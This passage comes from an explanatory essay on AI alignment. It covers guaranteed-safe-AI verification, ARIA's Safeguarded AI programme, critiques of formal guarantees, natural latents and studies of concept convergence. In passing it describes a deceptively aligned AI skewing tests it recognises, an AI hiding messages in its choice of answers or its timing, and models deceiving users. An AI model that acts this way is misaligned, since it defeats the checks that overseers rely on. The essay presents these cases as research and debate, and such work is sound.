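The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs would affect its surroundings. It should cover every effect that matters to safety, and where people are uncertain, it should allow for more possibilities than can really occur. The safety specification uses the world model's variables to state which effects are acceptable, for example by setting a maximum probability of a collision. Dalrymple and colleagues think the public should ideally decide how much risk to allow.

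The verifier checks the certificate, which may be a proof that the AI's output can never violate the specification in the world model, or a proof that the probability of a violation is below some bound. A weaker certificate gives an estimate that would approach a true bound with more computation.

Suppose developers want an AI to translate a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the Rust program to do the same thing as the original and to be free of certain security flaws. The world model describes the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A language model writes the Rust program and a proof that it meets the specification. If any step of the proof is invalid, the developers discard the translation.

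Nobody has to trust the language model or know how it thinks. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one only involves confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, which a few hundred lines of code can do. An AI with alien concepts would have to express its proposal in the world model's variables, and if it did this wrongly, the proof would fail. The AI therefore has to do the translating, whereas in eliciting latent knowledge the people who train the reporter have to do it.

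### A tank that must not overflow

Let x be the water level in a tank, which must never be above 10 at the end of a step. An amount w flows in during each step, and the world model assumes that w is between 0 and 1. The AI proposes a controller that drains 2 during any step that begins with the level at 8 or more, and otherwise drains nothing. The level after the step is then

x + w − 2 if x ≥ 8, and x + w if x < 8.

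To prove that the limit holds, it is enough to show that a level of 10 or less always leads to another level of 10 or less:

- If x is below 8, the next level is below 8 + 1 = 9.
- If x is between 8 and 10, the next level is at most 10 + 1 − 2 = 9.

A tank that starts at or below 10 therefore never rises above 10. The two cases cover every possible sequence of inflows, while a test could only try some of them. The controller could be a neural network with millions of weights, as long as someone could prove how much it drains at each level.

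Suppose a storm raises the real inflow to 3. An empty tank fills to 3, 6 and 9. The drain then opens, but it removes only 2 while 3 flows in, so the level rises to 10 and then 11. The tank passes its limit on the fifth step, although the proof is still valid. The mistake is in the world model, which limits the inflow to at most 1.

A more cautious world model would have helped. If it allowed inflows of up to 2, the next level would be at most 10 in both cases, so the same controller would still pass. With inflows of up to 3, the storm would be a counterexample, no valid proof could exist, and the owner would have had to find another controller. Allowing for more than can happen is called overapproximation. It makes the guarantee more reliable but rules out some controllers that would have worked.

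The world model might also be wrong about the sensors. If the gauge sticks at 5, the drain never opens. Treating the gauge reading as the true level is the same mistake as judging the SmartVault by its video.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trusted backup if observations contradict the world model. A flow meter would detect the storm on the first step, when the level was 3, leaving four steps to close the inlet.

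They also give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. One response is to approve an AI's output for a short period and then require a new certificate. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, which the proof does not contain.

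### From a water level to harm

The tank's owner can write "x ≤ 10" because the level is a single number that a gauge can measure. "Nobody is harmed" has no such variable, and a formal version would need definitions of harm and causation. Dalrymple and colleagues cite theoretical proposals for both but consider neither easy to formalise in general.

They give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person and their circumstances, so the world model would need to be extremely detailed. The developers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs, which work on eliciting latent knowledge has not produced.

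A specification might replace harm with something easier to measure, such as the number of people admitted to hospital. But an AI searching for the best way to satisfy this specification might keep injured people away from hospitals, a problem Dalrymple and colleagues consider serious. Researchers could instead try to learn the specification from people's choices, but even unlimited data often fits several accounts of what people want.

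Another option is to write the specification in logic but use a neural network to detect when a concept such as "injured" applies. The proof would establish that the network will not classify anyone as injured. That would guarantee people's safety only if the network had learned the human concept.

Narrower specifications avoid some of these problems. Engineers can specify how far a car must stay from people and objects, even though nobody can formally define what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly in every image. Similarly, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, proposes that a biosafety board list the DNA sequences a synthesis machine may make. Board members would use ordinary human judgment to decide what is harmful, and the proof would establish only that the machine makes nothing outside the list.

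### Grades of assurance

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table summarises the grades. "Fuzzing" means automatically generating inputs in search of one that causes a failure.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
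| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Panel of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, checked against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models fully audited by experts | Handwritten, for a few properties that are easy to formalise | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks for some human concepts | Fuzzing based on outputs |
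| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | AI-written parts, all audited by people | Fuzzing that also uses internal states |
| 6 | – | Handwritten, for comprehensive safety properties | Search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | Level 7, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
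| 9 | – | – | Proven upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | – | – | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They regard only the top three levels of verifier as strong enough. One system can combine several levels of world model, such as rigorous physics for its sensors and a looser model for the people around it. The looser model could list everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the proof would have to hold for every action on the list.

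The most plausible designs use levels 3 and 4, where people must either audit the concepts or trust that a network has learned them. The highest levels can be impractical. A level 5 world model would require the tank's controller to work for any inflow, which is impossible with a drain of fixed size. A level 7 specification would require a complete formal account of human values.

### Why testing is not enough

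Dalrymple and colleagues argue that dangerous AI systems should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants, and that testing alone cannot show that they do. Testers can miss failures that attackers later find. For example, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its public release.

Tests can support a numerical estimate, but only under strong assumptions. If a driverless car completes a million miles without needing intervention, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The evidence is fairly weak, because a car with exactly that rate would have a 37 per cent chance of completing the distance without a failure. The estimate also assumes that the roads stay the same, but other drivers might become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. A deceptively aligned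 AI that could recognise tests would deliberately make the results misleading.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory eventually reduced the failure rate to under 0.4 per cent per decade. The comparison is encouraging for the use of theory, but a bridge can affect the world in far fewer ways than a general-purpose AI can.

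Dalrymple and colleagues do not claim that a separate world model is the only way to get a quantitative guarantee. Researchers might extract a readable policy from a neural network and prove it safe. The mechanistic estimates that ARC hopes to develop would also give a numerical risk without relying only on tests. But Dalrymple and colleagues suspect that a world model will often be simpler than a policy that acts well in the world. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than any program that plays chess well.

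A formal specification also makes public oversight easier. A regulator can read the specification and its assumptions and object to either, which is much harder when a developer's choices are hidden in training data.

### Scientist AI

It may be impossible to write an accurate world model by hand for something as complicated as an economy, and machine-learned models are often confidently wrong in new situations. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author of the framework, has proposed a design called Scientist AI that would learn many possible theories of the world and keep track of how likely each one is. If T is a theory and D is the data, the AI estimates P(T | D), which is proportional to

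P(D | T) × P(T),

the probability of the data under the theory times the theory's initial probability.

Suppose past readings from the tank leave a 90 per cent probability that the inflow never exceeds 1 and a 10 per cent probability that it can reach 3. The proof for the original controller holds only under the theory that the inflow never exceeds 1. The owner can therefore be only 90 per cent sure that the tank will stay within its limit. A controller that drains 3 whenever the level is at least 7 would be safe under both theories.

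Exact calculations of this kind usually take far too much computation, so a neural network would learn to sample theories roughly in proportion to their probability. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the approximation to approach the correct probabilities with more training. But at any given time, the network may have missed an important theory. If it never sampled a theory with an inflow of 3, its estimate of the original controller's safety would be too high.

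Dalrymple and colleagues suggest favouring theories that an AI can convert into ordinary language and back with little error, so that people can inspect them. This would work well if accurate theories tend to use concepts that people can understand. Under a severe ontology mismatch, the most accurate theories might have no such translation, and requiring one would make the predictions worse.

### What engineers have verified so far

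The strongest existing guarantees are for software. One example concerns seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps programs separate. Proofcraft (2026), a software verification company, announced a proof that on AArch64, a widely used type of processor, seL4 prevents programs from learning information without authorisation. Together with earlier proofs, this shows that an attack on an unimportant program cannot spread to a critical one, provided that a published list of assumptions holds.

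Verified software has also survived deliberate attacks. In HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, expert attackers spent a long time trying to break into systems with verified components, including seL4. They failed to break the verified components, even on a helicopter built to carry people. But the effort needed to write proofs has historically grown very quickly with the size of the system.

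AI has started to reduce that effort. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, an essay from the British research agency ARIA, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The AI then proved that decompressing a compressed file restores the original data. This specification is clear and useful but incomplete, because a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

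Engineers also use formal models for some physical systems, such as controllers for aircraft and self-driving cars, where they know or can control the operating conditions. These systems are much simpler than the ones Dalrymple and colleagues ultimately want guarantees for. For both the software and the physical systems, engineers already had words and variables for what they wanted to specify.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

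The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on this approach since mid-2024 through a £59m programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed and initially directed. An early version of ARIA's web page *Safeguarded AI* described the programme's purpose as developing safety standards for transformational AI. Dalrymple planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries while a "gatekeeper" checked its outputs against a formal specification. He hoped this would help build agreement to deploy powerful AI only with such gatekeepers.

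The original plan had three parts. Researchers would develop mathematical languages and software for writing world models, specifications and certificates. ARIA funded 22 theory projects for this and asked the researchers to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages. A non-profit would receive £18m to train AI systems to use the tools. Other teams would then apply the results to problems such as balancing energy networks and designing clinical trials. By April 2025 nine teams were working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025).

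ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the last four or five leading models had exceeded his expectations. He now expected general-purpose AI to acquire most of the necessary skills soon without special funding, and thought he would probably have rejected every applicant.

The agency then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications. That round was meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA had hypothesized that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, but said rapid progress had disproved this. ARIA let existing application projects run to their scheduled end. The team on one of them had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

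Dalrymple became an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run it from the start, became its director. In May 2026, Ammann set out a revised aim in *Safeguarded AI*. AI agents can write software much faster than people can check it, so the programme would develop tools that let large numbers of agents produce formally verified software, hardware designs and models. Ammann considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and prioritised protecting society against attacks and accidents.

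By late 2026 ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects, whose targets ranged from software for containing AI agents to code used on millions of Android devices. It also had a rolling call open for further proposals, under which it asks teams to work in eight-week sprints and a separate partner tries to break each verified system. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that at least seven of the 22 theory projects had closed. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

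The new aim reduces how much the programme could protect against an AI with alien concepts. Under the original plan, a gatekeeper would have checked every proposal from a powerful AI, however the AI reached it. The current projects can make software harder to attack, but they do not put a gatekeeper between a general-purpose AI and the world.

They also give AI a larger role in preparing the proofs and specifications. Ammann does not want people to trust the AI blindly, but acknowledges that its usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable it is. One of the thesis's open questions is whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030. A verifier can catch a bad proof from a misaligned assistant, but people have to audit the specifications themselves because the verifier cannot detect subtle flaws in them.

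### The dispute over real-world guarantees

Critics doubt that formal guarantees will ever extend to the open-ended settings where powerful AI could do the most damage. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written before the programme changed direction, replies to several of them, mainly Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Dickson wrote the essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, and Hatfield-Dodds gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

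**Validating the world model.** Dickson objects that a proof can only be about a simplified and uncertain model of the world. Ammann agrees, but replies that a model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50, which is correct whether the temperature is 20 or 45. Dickson also argues that a guarantee would need very detailed data about the starting state of the world. The tank example supports Ammann on this point, because its proof works for any starting level up to 10.

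Someone still has to establish that the bounds are true. Years of records might justify a limit on the flow into a tank, but nobody can list everything that might matter in a whole society. A model loose enough to cover every possibility would make almost any plan look dangerous, so the verifier would reject almost all of them. Hatfield-Dodds finds it laughable to claim that useful and reliable bounds of this kind are feasible.

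Dalrymple and colleagues' more general defence is that an AI that could reliably carry out complicated plans against humanity would need to predict the world well, so if AI can be that dangerous, accurate world models must be possible. But this implies only that the AI could have such a model. If the AI's model used alien concepts, people might be unable to audit it or write a specification in its terms.

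Ammann's other defence is to monitor the system and switch to a backup when the world model fails. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of monitoring but argues that it would be pointless if there were really a guarantee. This objection is too strong, because the guarantee depends on the world model and the monitor checks whether that model still holds. But monitoring only works if people can detect the failure in time to respond, which is easier with a rising water level than with an AI that is gradually manipulating its users.

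**Physical systems.** Dickson points out that verifying the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars did not verify the landing itself, since a short circuit could still have made the software fail. Ammann replies that a model often needs to represent only one level of detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the robot could beat most human players. This is good evidence that simple models can be useful, but weaker evidence that they can support guarantees, because the simulation had no proven limit on its error.

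Attackers have also broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. Omohundro and Max Tegmark propose building up from simple sensors and chips that have their own physics-based proofs. Dickson asks how anyone would know that a particular machine matched the one in the proof. Ammann would use tamper-resistant hardware and link each certificate to its system cryptographically. This is a standard problem in safety engineering, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes the match between the verified model and the real system among its criteria for judging formal evidence.

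Dickson says advocates promise failure rates of zero for complex systems in the physical world, when they could at best obtain guarantees for short periods. Ammann says the framework also allows proven limits on risk, such as at most a 1 per cent chance that a component overheats.

Guarantees that cover only a short time can also be useful if there is a reliable backup. Suppose the tank has a simple backup controller that always drains 2, and the inflow really is at most 1. Whenever the level is 9 or less, an untrusted AI can safely control the drain for one step. Even if it drains nothing, the level will be at most 10, and the backup can then lower it. The verifier only has to check one step ahead and doesn't need a complete account of what the AI is trying to do.

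**Incomplete specifications.** Ammann also quotes a criticism from Tom Dietterich, who argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world because this would require perfect knowledge of one's own uncertainty. Ammann replies that a guarantee can forbid certain states, such as a water level above 10, without completely defining safety. Narrow AI systems could also help people find gaps in a specification by generating cases with surprising results.

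This reply works best where people already know which states are dangerous. Ammann considers the approach unsuitable for chatbots and for problems that depend heavily on what particular individuals do, but promising for power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use such well-understood settings to argue that the approach is feasible, but dangerous general-purpose AI to argue that it is important. This is the most damaging criticism, because success in the easier settings would not show that people can write specifications for the harder ones.

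Ammann answers that many narrow applications could together protect much of society. Verified software and infrastructure would limit the damage that criminals or a rogue AI could do. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that better software security would be valuable but does not regard it as an AI safety agenda in itself. Others in the discussion argue that security matters directly to AI safety because it could prevent the theft of powerful models.

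**Biological risks.** Dickson does not expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines. Ammann suggests checking whether any protein in a virus could help it enter human cells by interacting with proteins on the cells' surface. If none could, the virus would count as safe. This check would be very cautious and would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it covers only viral infection, while the framework's example specification for DNA synthesis also covers toxic chemicals. Ammann acknowledges that the full plan is beyond current capabilities.

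An AI might also use its choice among several acceptable answers to send a hidden message or influence people. With 1,024 acceptable answers, the choice could carry 10 bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or refuse, which would convey at most one bit. But most practical problems have many good solutions, and one reader asked how much economically valuable work could meet this requirement. Another noted that the AI might still send information through the time it took to answer.

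Dickson expected AI to help more with finding proofs than with the harder work of modelling the world and writing specifications. Ammann expected AI assistants to help with all three, while people checked the models and specifications. AI has since become very good at finding proofs. In the 2026 thesis, Ammann expects that as proofs grow in scale, the specifications and assumptions will become the main things people must trust. This fits Dickson's view that modelling and specification are harder than finding proofs.

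Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another participant thought this unfair to a framework less than a year old, and suggested that projects funded by ARIA and others would serve as tests. ARIA's cybersecurity projects can test whether AI makes it practical to verify important software. With the second round of physical applications cancelled, these projects will provide little evidence about whether people can write a sound world model for an AI acting in an open-ended setting.

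## The case for relying on shared concepts, and the evidence

Eliciting latent knowledge, heuristic explanations and guaranteed safe AI are all difficult, largely because they have to work even if an AI's concepts are very unlike human ones. If capable AI systems share most human concepts, developers can use simpler methods, such as training on human labels and giving instructions in ordinary language. Researchers who expect shared concepts argue partly from mathematics and partly from the behaviour of current models.

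### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that under certain conditions a concept in one reasoner's model must have a translation in another's. They consider two reasoners who make the same predictions about some observations but explain them with different latent variables, which are variables that a reasoner infers and does not observe. Let one reasoner be a person with a concept C, and the other an AI with a variable A. Divide the observations into two parts, X₁ and X₂. The theorem needs two conditions:

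- C is redundant. Someone who knows only X₁ can work out C, and so can someone who knows only X₂.
- A mediates between the parts. For someone who already knows A, learning X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | A) = P(X₁ | A) × P(X₂ | A).

If both conditions hold, the human concept C is a function of the AI's variable A. For any fixed value of A, the value of C worked out from X₁ is independent of the value worked out from X₂. But these two values are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of an exact copy of itself only if it never varies. Each value of A therefore allows only one value of C.

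Temperature is an example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring any small region gives nearly the same temperature, and regions far apart have almost nothing else in common. An AI might never use the concept of temperature, but if its variables account for everything that distant regions have in common, anyone who knew those variables could calculate the temperature.

In practice the conditions usually hold only approximately. Suppose each part of the observations leaves at most ε₁ bits of uncertainty about C, and A fails to explain at most ε₂ bits of the dependence between the parts. Then A leaves at most

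ε₂ + 2ε₁

bits of uncertainty about C. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If she considers every bias equally likely beforehand, the two results nearly always agree, and the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε₂ is zero. The bias therefore determines the result to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit of uncertainty for someone who knows nothing about the coin.

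The theorem also has a converse. Suppose a person wants a concept that will translate into the AI's variables whichever mediating variables the AI uses. The AI might use only X₁ or only X₂, since each mediates, so the concept must be a function of each one separately, which makes it redundant. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable a natural latent if it is redundant and mediates. Any two natural latents for the same parts determine each other.

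They also give reasons to expect many kinds of learner to use natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest summary that explains how the parts are related, so a system with limited room to pass information along will tend to use it. It is also the largest summary that every part contains, so a system that must cope with some unreliable inputs will tend to track it. Human language suggests something similar, because babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they had already picked out its likely meanings.

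### Where the theorem's conditions could fail

Some concepts may not be natural latents. Two parts of the world have an exact natural latent only if some quantity can be determined from either part alone (the redundancy condition) and the parts are independent given that quantity. Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. But whether a medical treatment was in the patient's interest may depend on a fact recorded in only one place, and then the redundancy condition fails.

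The theorem is also limited to observations about which the person and the AI make the same predictions, though Wentworth and Lorell allow them to disagree about others. A much stronger AI will predict many things that people cannot, and people will most want its help with those.

Even when the conditions nearly hold, the guarantee applies only on average across cases. Suppose two cameras point at a pedestal where a diamond stands about half the time. When both cameras show a diamond, it is a fake one time in a thousand. A picture from either camera then leaves at most about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether a real diamond is there, so the redundancy condition almost holds. But a variable that recorded only whether the cameras show a diamond would satisfy the theorem's bound and still be wrong about every fake. These cases motivate work on eliciting latent knowledge.

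Finally, a function from the AI's variables to a human concept may exist but be far too complicated to find. The theorem doesn't limit the length of that function's description, so it doesn't rule out Christiano's counterexamples, which depend on that length. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that two reasoners would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents. Their result makes it less plausible that concepts like temperature are untranslatable, but it gives little reason to expect the translation to be short.

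### What depends on the hypothesis

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth traces most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the hypothesis failed badly, he would agree that 99 per cent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Developers could not then give an AI human values, because nothing inside it would correspond to those values. An AI that wanted to keep humans around would use its own concept of a human, and might replace people with something that fitted the concept but took fewer resources. He would also expect AI systems' concepts to become more alien as the systems became more powerful.

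If the hypothesis holds, most human concepts have a faithful and fairly short translation into the AI's internal language. Instruction-following, interpretability and even training an AI to share human values then become possible again. Wentworth thinks the hypothesis is more likely to hold, but gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being basically right.

Yudkowsky replied that even if an AI contained a good match for what its builders intended, machine learning might be unable to aim the AI at it reliably. He guessed that this separate worry accounted for more of the disagreement. Wentworth agreed that ordinary training would probably fail to aim an AI reliably. He hopes for other techniques, such as finding the part of a network that searches for ways to reach a goal and giving it a new goal. So he thinks most alignment methods need shared concepts, but he doesn't regard them as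 a solution.

A commenter on the essay disputed Yudkowsky's view that human values would be especially hard to find inside an AI. The commenter argued that an AI can predict people more efficiently by modeling them as pursuing goals, so it should represent those goals explicitly. Similarly, a teacher can better predict students' mistakes on a math problem if she knows the correct answer. This is a good argument that an AI would know what people value, but the commenter saw no reason for the AI to want the same things.

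### Dalrymple's change of view

David Dalrymple designed ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme on the assumption that nobody could trust the AI. He now goes further than Wentworth and thinks recent language models have learned what it means to be good.

He described how he reached this view in *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. As a young man he assumed that a very intelligent machine would also be wise. AlphaGo Zero changed his mind. It learned Go without studying human games and became stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had learned from them, which suggested to him that an AI could become dangerously capable without acquiring human values. He later checked each new language model for signs of wisdom and found none until 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 impressed him.

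Dalrymple set out his new position in *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (January 2026), an exchange with Gabriel Alfour, who campaigns for slower AI development. He still thinks strategic ability can exist without morality, but he believes the most efficient way to acquire strategic ability in practice is to learn almost all human concepts and make them more coherent. In his view, somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped the natural abstraction behind them.

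He accepts that these models often try to deceive their users. He compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam. The student's mistakes differ from those of someone who never understood it, and practice is more likely to correct them.

In a companion interview by Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* (2026), Dalrymple said he expects an AI that starts with roughly the right values to improve them by reflecting on them. But he thinks describing any suitable starting point takes perhaps billions of bits of information, which language models get from human literature before they are rewarded for achieving anything. He thinks training from scratch on rewards alone would almost never find such a starting point, and he still regards AlphaZero as an example of a capable AI with no morality.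 His optimism is therefore limited to AI that begins with human culture.

He also points to research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may praise Hitler when asked about its favourite politician. Dalrymple infers that models have a natural internal direction running from good to evil, and that training them on any real virtue should move them towards good in general. In the interview with Vals he put the remaining risk from AI at 5 to 8 per cent, which he still considered unacceptable. He later told The Cognitive Revolution that it was below 5 per cent.

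### Alfour's reply

Alfour denies that any human or AI has discovered a natural abstraction of good. People reason fairly well about morality in situations close to their ordinary experience, but their intuitions and moral systems fail badly elsewhere. He finds that language models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the wording of the prompt. He also thinks it is easier for a model to learn people's understanding of good than to learn what is good.

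This last objection has the same structure as the problem of the two reporters. A model that has grasped goodness and a model that predicts what thoughtful people will approve of give the same answers whenever thoughtful people are right. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that wrote the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution episode, raised this ambiguity about its own agreement with Dalrymple. The ambiguity is hard to resolve through conversation, because the person judging the answers can rely only on human judgment.

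Dalrymple's main evidence is his own long experience of talking to models, which he told The Cognitive Revolution was not rigorous enough to pass on to others. Alfour argues that anyone, however intelligent, who spends a long time with a system comes to share its associations and tastes, which makes their impressions of it less trustworthy. He would give more weight to someone who had put models in many realistic moral situations and classified how they acted. Dalrymple partly agrees and recommends that some people avoid language models altogether as a precaution.

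They also disagree about what humanity's failure to settle moral questions implies. Dalrymple compares morality to physics, where nobody has reconciled quantum mechanics with general relativity but few people conclude that there are no laws to find. He also notes that mathematicians could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before they had a formal definition of an integral. Alfour replies that if morality were like integration, people would by now have an accepted definition and whole classes of solved problems. His argument counts against a simple, easily discovered abstraction of good, but not against one too difficult for people to find unaided. People would also find it hard to confirm that a model had found an abstraction of that more difficult kind.

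### Vision and language models

It is easier to measure whether AI systems organise ordinary things in the same way. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis and tested it on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. A vision model converts each picture into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. Items that a model treats as similar get similar lists.

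For each item, the researchers found the ten nearest neighbours according to each model and counted how many the two models shared. More capable language models shared more neighbours with vision models. A vision model trained without captions cannot have got its categories from them, so this looked like good evidence that the world itself leads learners to similar concepts.

Part of the trend was a measurement artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher on standard similarity measures even when they have nothing in common. Larger networks represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and longer lists resemble each other more by chance. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues estimated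 these effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then corrected the scores.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between the language model's ability and one standard measure of overall similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. So more capable models agree more about which items are close to each other, but there is much less evidence that their representations become alike as a whole.

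*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that some agreement between models extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers joined all the items in each model's representation with the shortest possible tree of links, then compared which links two models shared. More capable models shared more links, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction. But when the shared links also had to have similar lengths, the scores fell and the trend flattened, so the models increasingly agree about which things are related, but much less about how closely.

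A more serious criticism is that the test is too small. Among only 1,024 items, a car may have the same nearest neighbour in two models because there are hardly any other cars. Among millions, its nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, measured this effect with one vision model and one language model. The table gives the share of nearest neighbours the two models had in common.

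| Items to choose from | Nearest neighbour only | Ten nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million | 0.001 | 0.008 |

With 15 million items, the vision and language models shared about one neighbour for every 12 items tested, counting ten neighbours per item. This is still far above chance, but two identical representations would agree completely however many items there were. Agreement between two vision models, or between two language models, held steady as the collection grew. Agreement between vision and language models also held steady when Koepke and colleagues compared larger neighbourhoods containing 1 per cent of the collection. They conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange items differently within them.

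Koepke and colleagues also found that the link between ability and agreement weakened for newer language models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, traced some of this weakening to poor captions. They tested 21 language models against a recent vision model. The correlation between a language model's score on a broad knowledge test and its agreement with the vision model was 0.46 with short, noisy Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when another model shortened the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so a caption's quality seems to matter more than its length.

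With good captions, the best pairs of vision and language models shared more than 30 per cent of their neighbours, compared with about 50 per cent for models that handle the same kind of data. Agreement did not rise significantly with skill at mathematical word problems. Herbst and colleagues again used collections of 1,024 items, so their results showed the trend again for broad categories but did not address the criticism about fine distinctions. Koepke and colleagues had found that richer captions did not produce fine-grained agreement.

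Safety depends on fine distinctions within broad categories, such as the difference between a real diamond and a convincing fake, or between an honest report and a skilfully misleading one. If a vision model and a language model arrange such cases differently, at least one of them must also differ from people. Translation may still be possible, because both models may contain the information needed to tell a diamond from a fake.

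A similar arrangement also doesn't prove that two models represent the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similar internal structure is not enough, because something also has to determine what the structure represents. A feature that responds to diamonds and to perfect fakes could represent "diamond" and respond to the fakes by mistake, or it could correctly represent "diamond or perfect fake". Comparing the feature's neighbours in two models would not show which.

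Most of these studies concern static pictures and text. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports that convergence is largely unexplored among models that predict the effects of actions. Yudkowsky expects human and AI concepts to diverge more when they are tied to action, so the existing measurements mostly cover concepts on which he already expects agreement.

### Dictionaries of features

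Researchers also look for concepts inside a single model. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time. Many of these features have a meaning that people recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

If these features were the model's own concepts, two dictionaries for the same model should contain the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. When the dictionaries had 131,000 features and were trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30 per cent of them. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a complete list of what the model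 uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features each on the small language model GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75 per cent chance of closely matching one in another dictionary. Most features reappeared either in nearly every dictionary or in almost none. Paulo and Belrose's example used a different model, dictionary size and way of matching features, so the higher figure does not contradict theirs.

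Removing the stable features also damaged GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features tended to respond to superficial details such as capital letters or fragments of words, while stable ones more often corresponded to phrases and broader meanings. Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but as a group they covered much the same region of the model's activations each time. Similarly, two people might divide the same range of colours at different points.

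Much of the disagreement between dictionaries therefore comes from the tool, so it is poor evidence that models have alien concepts. The tool's influence also weakens arguments in the other direction, because finding a feature that people recognise does not show that the model reasons with it. Gerasimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which automatic methods found plausible meanings for features even in networks with random weights. A stable feature is only one that the same method keeps finding in the same model, so a model with alien concepts could have stable features too.

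### Chess concepts that people had to learn

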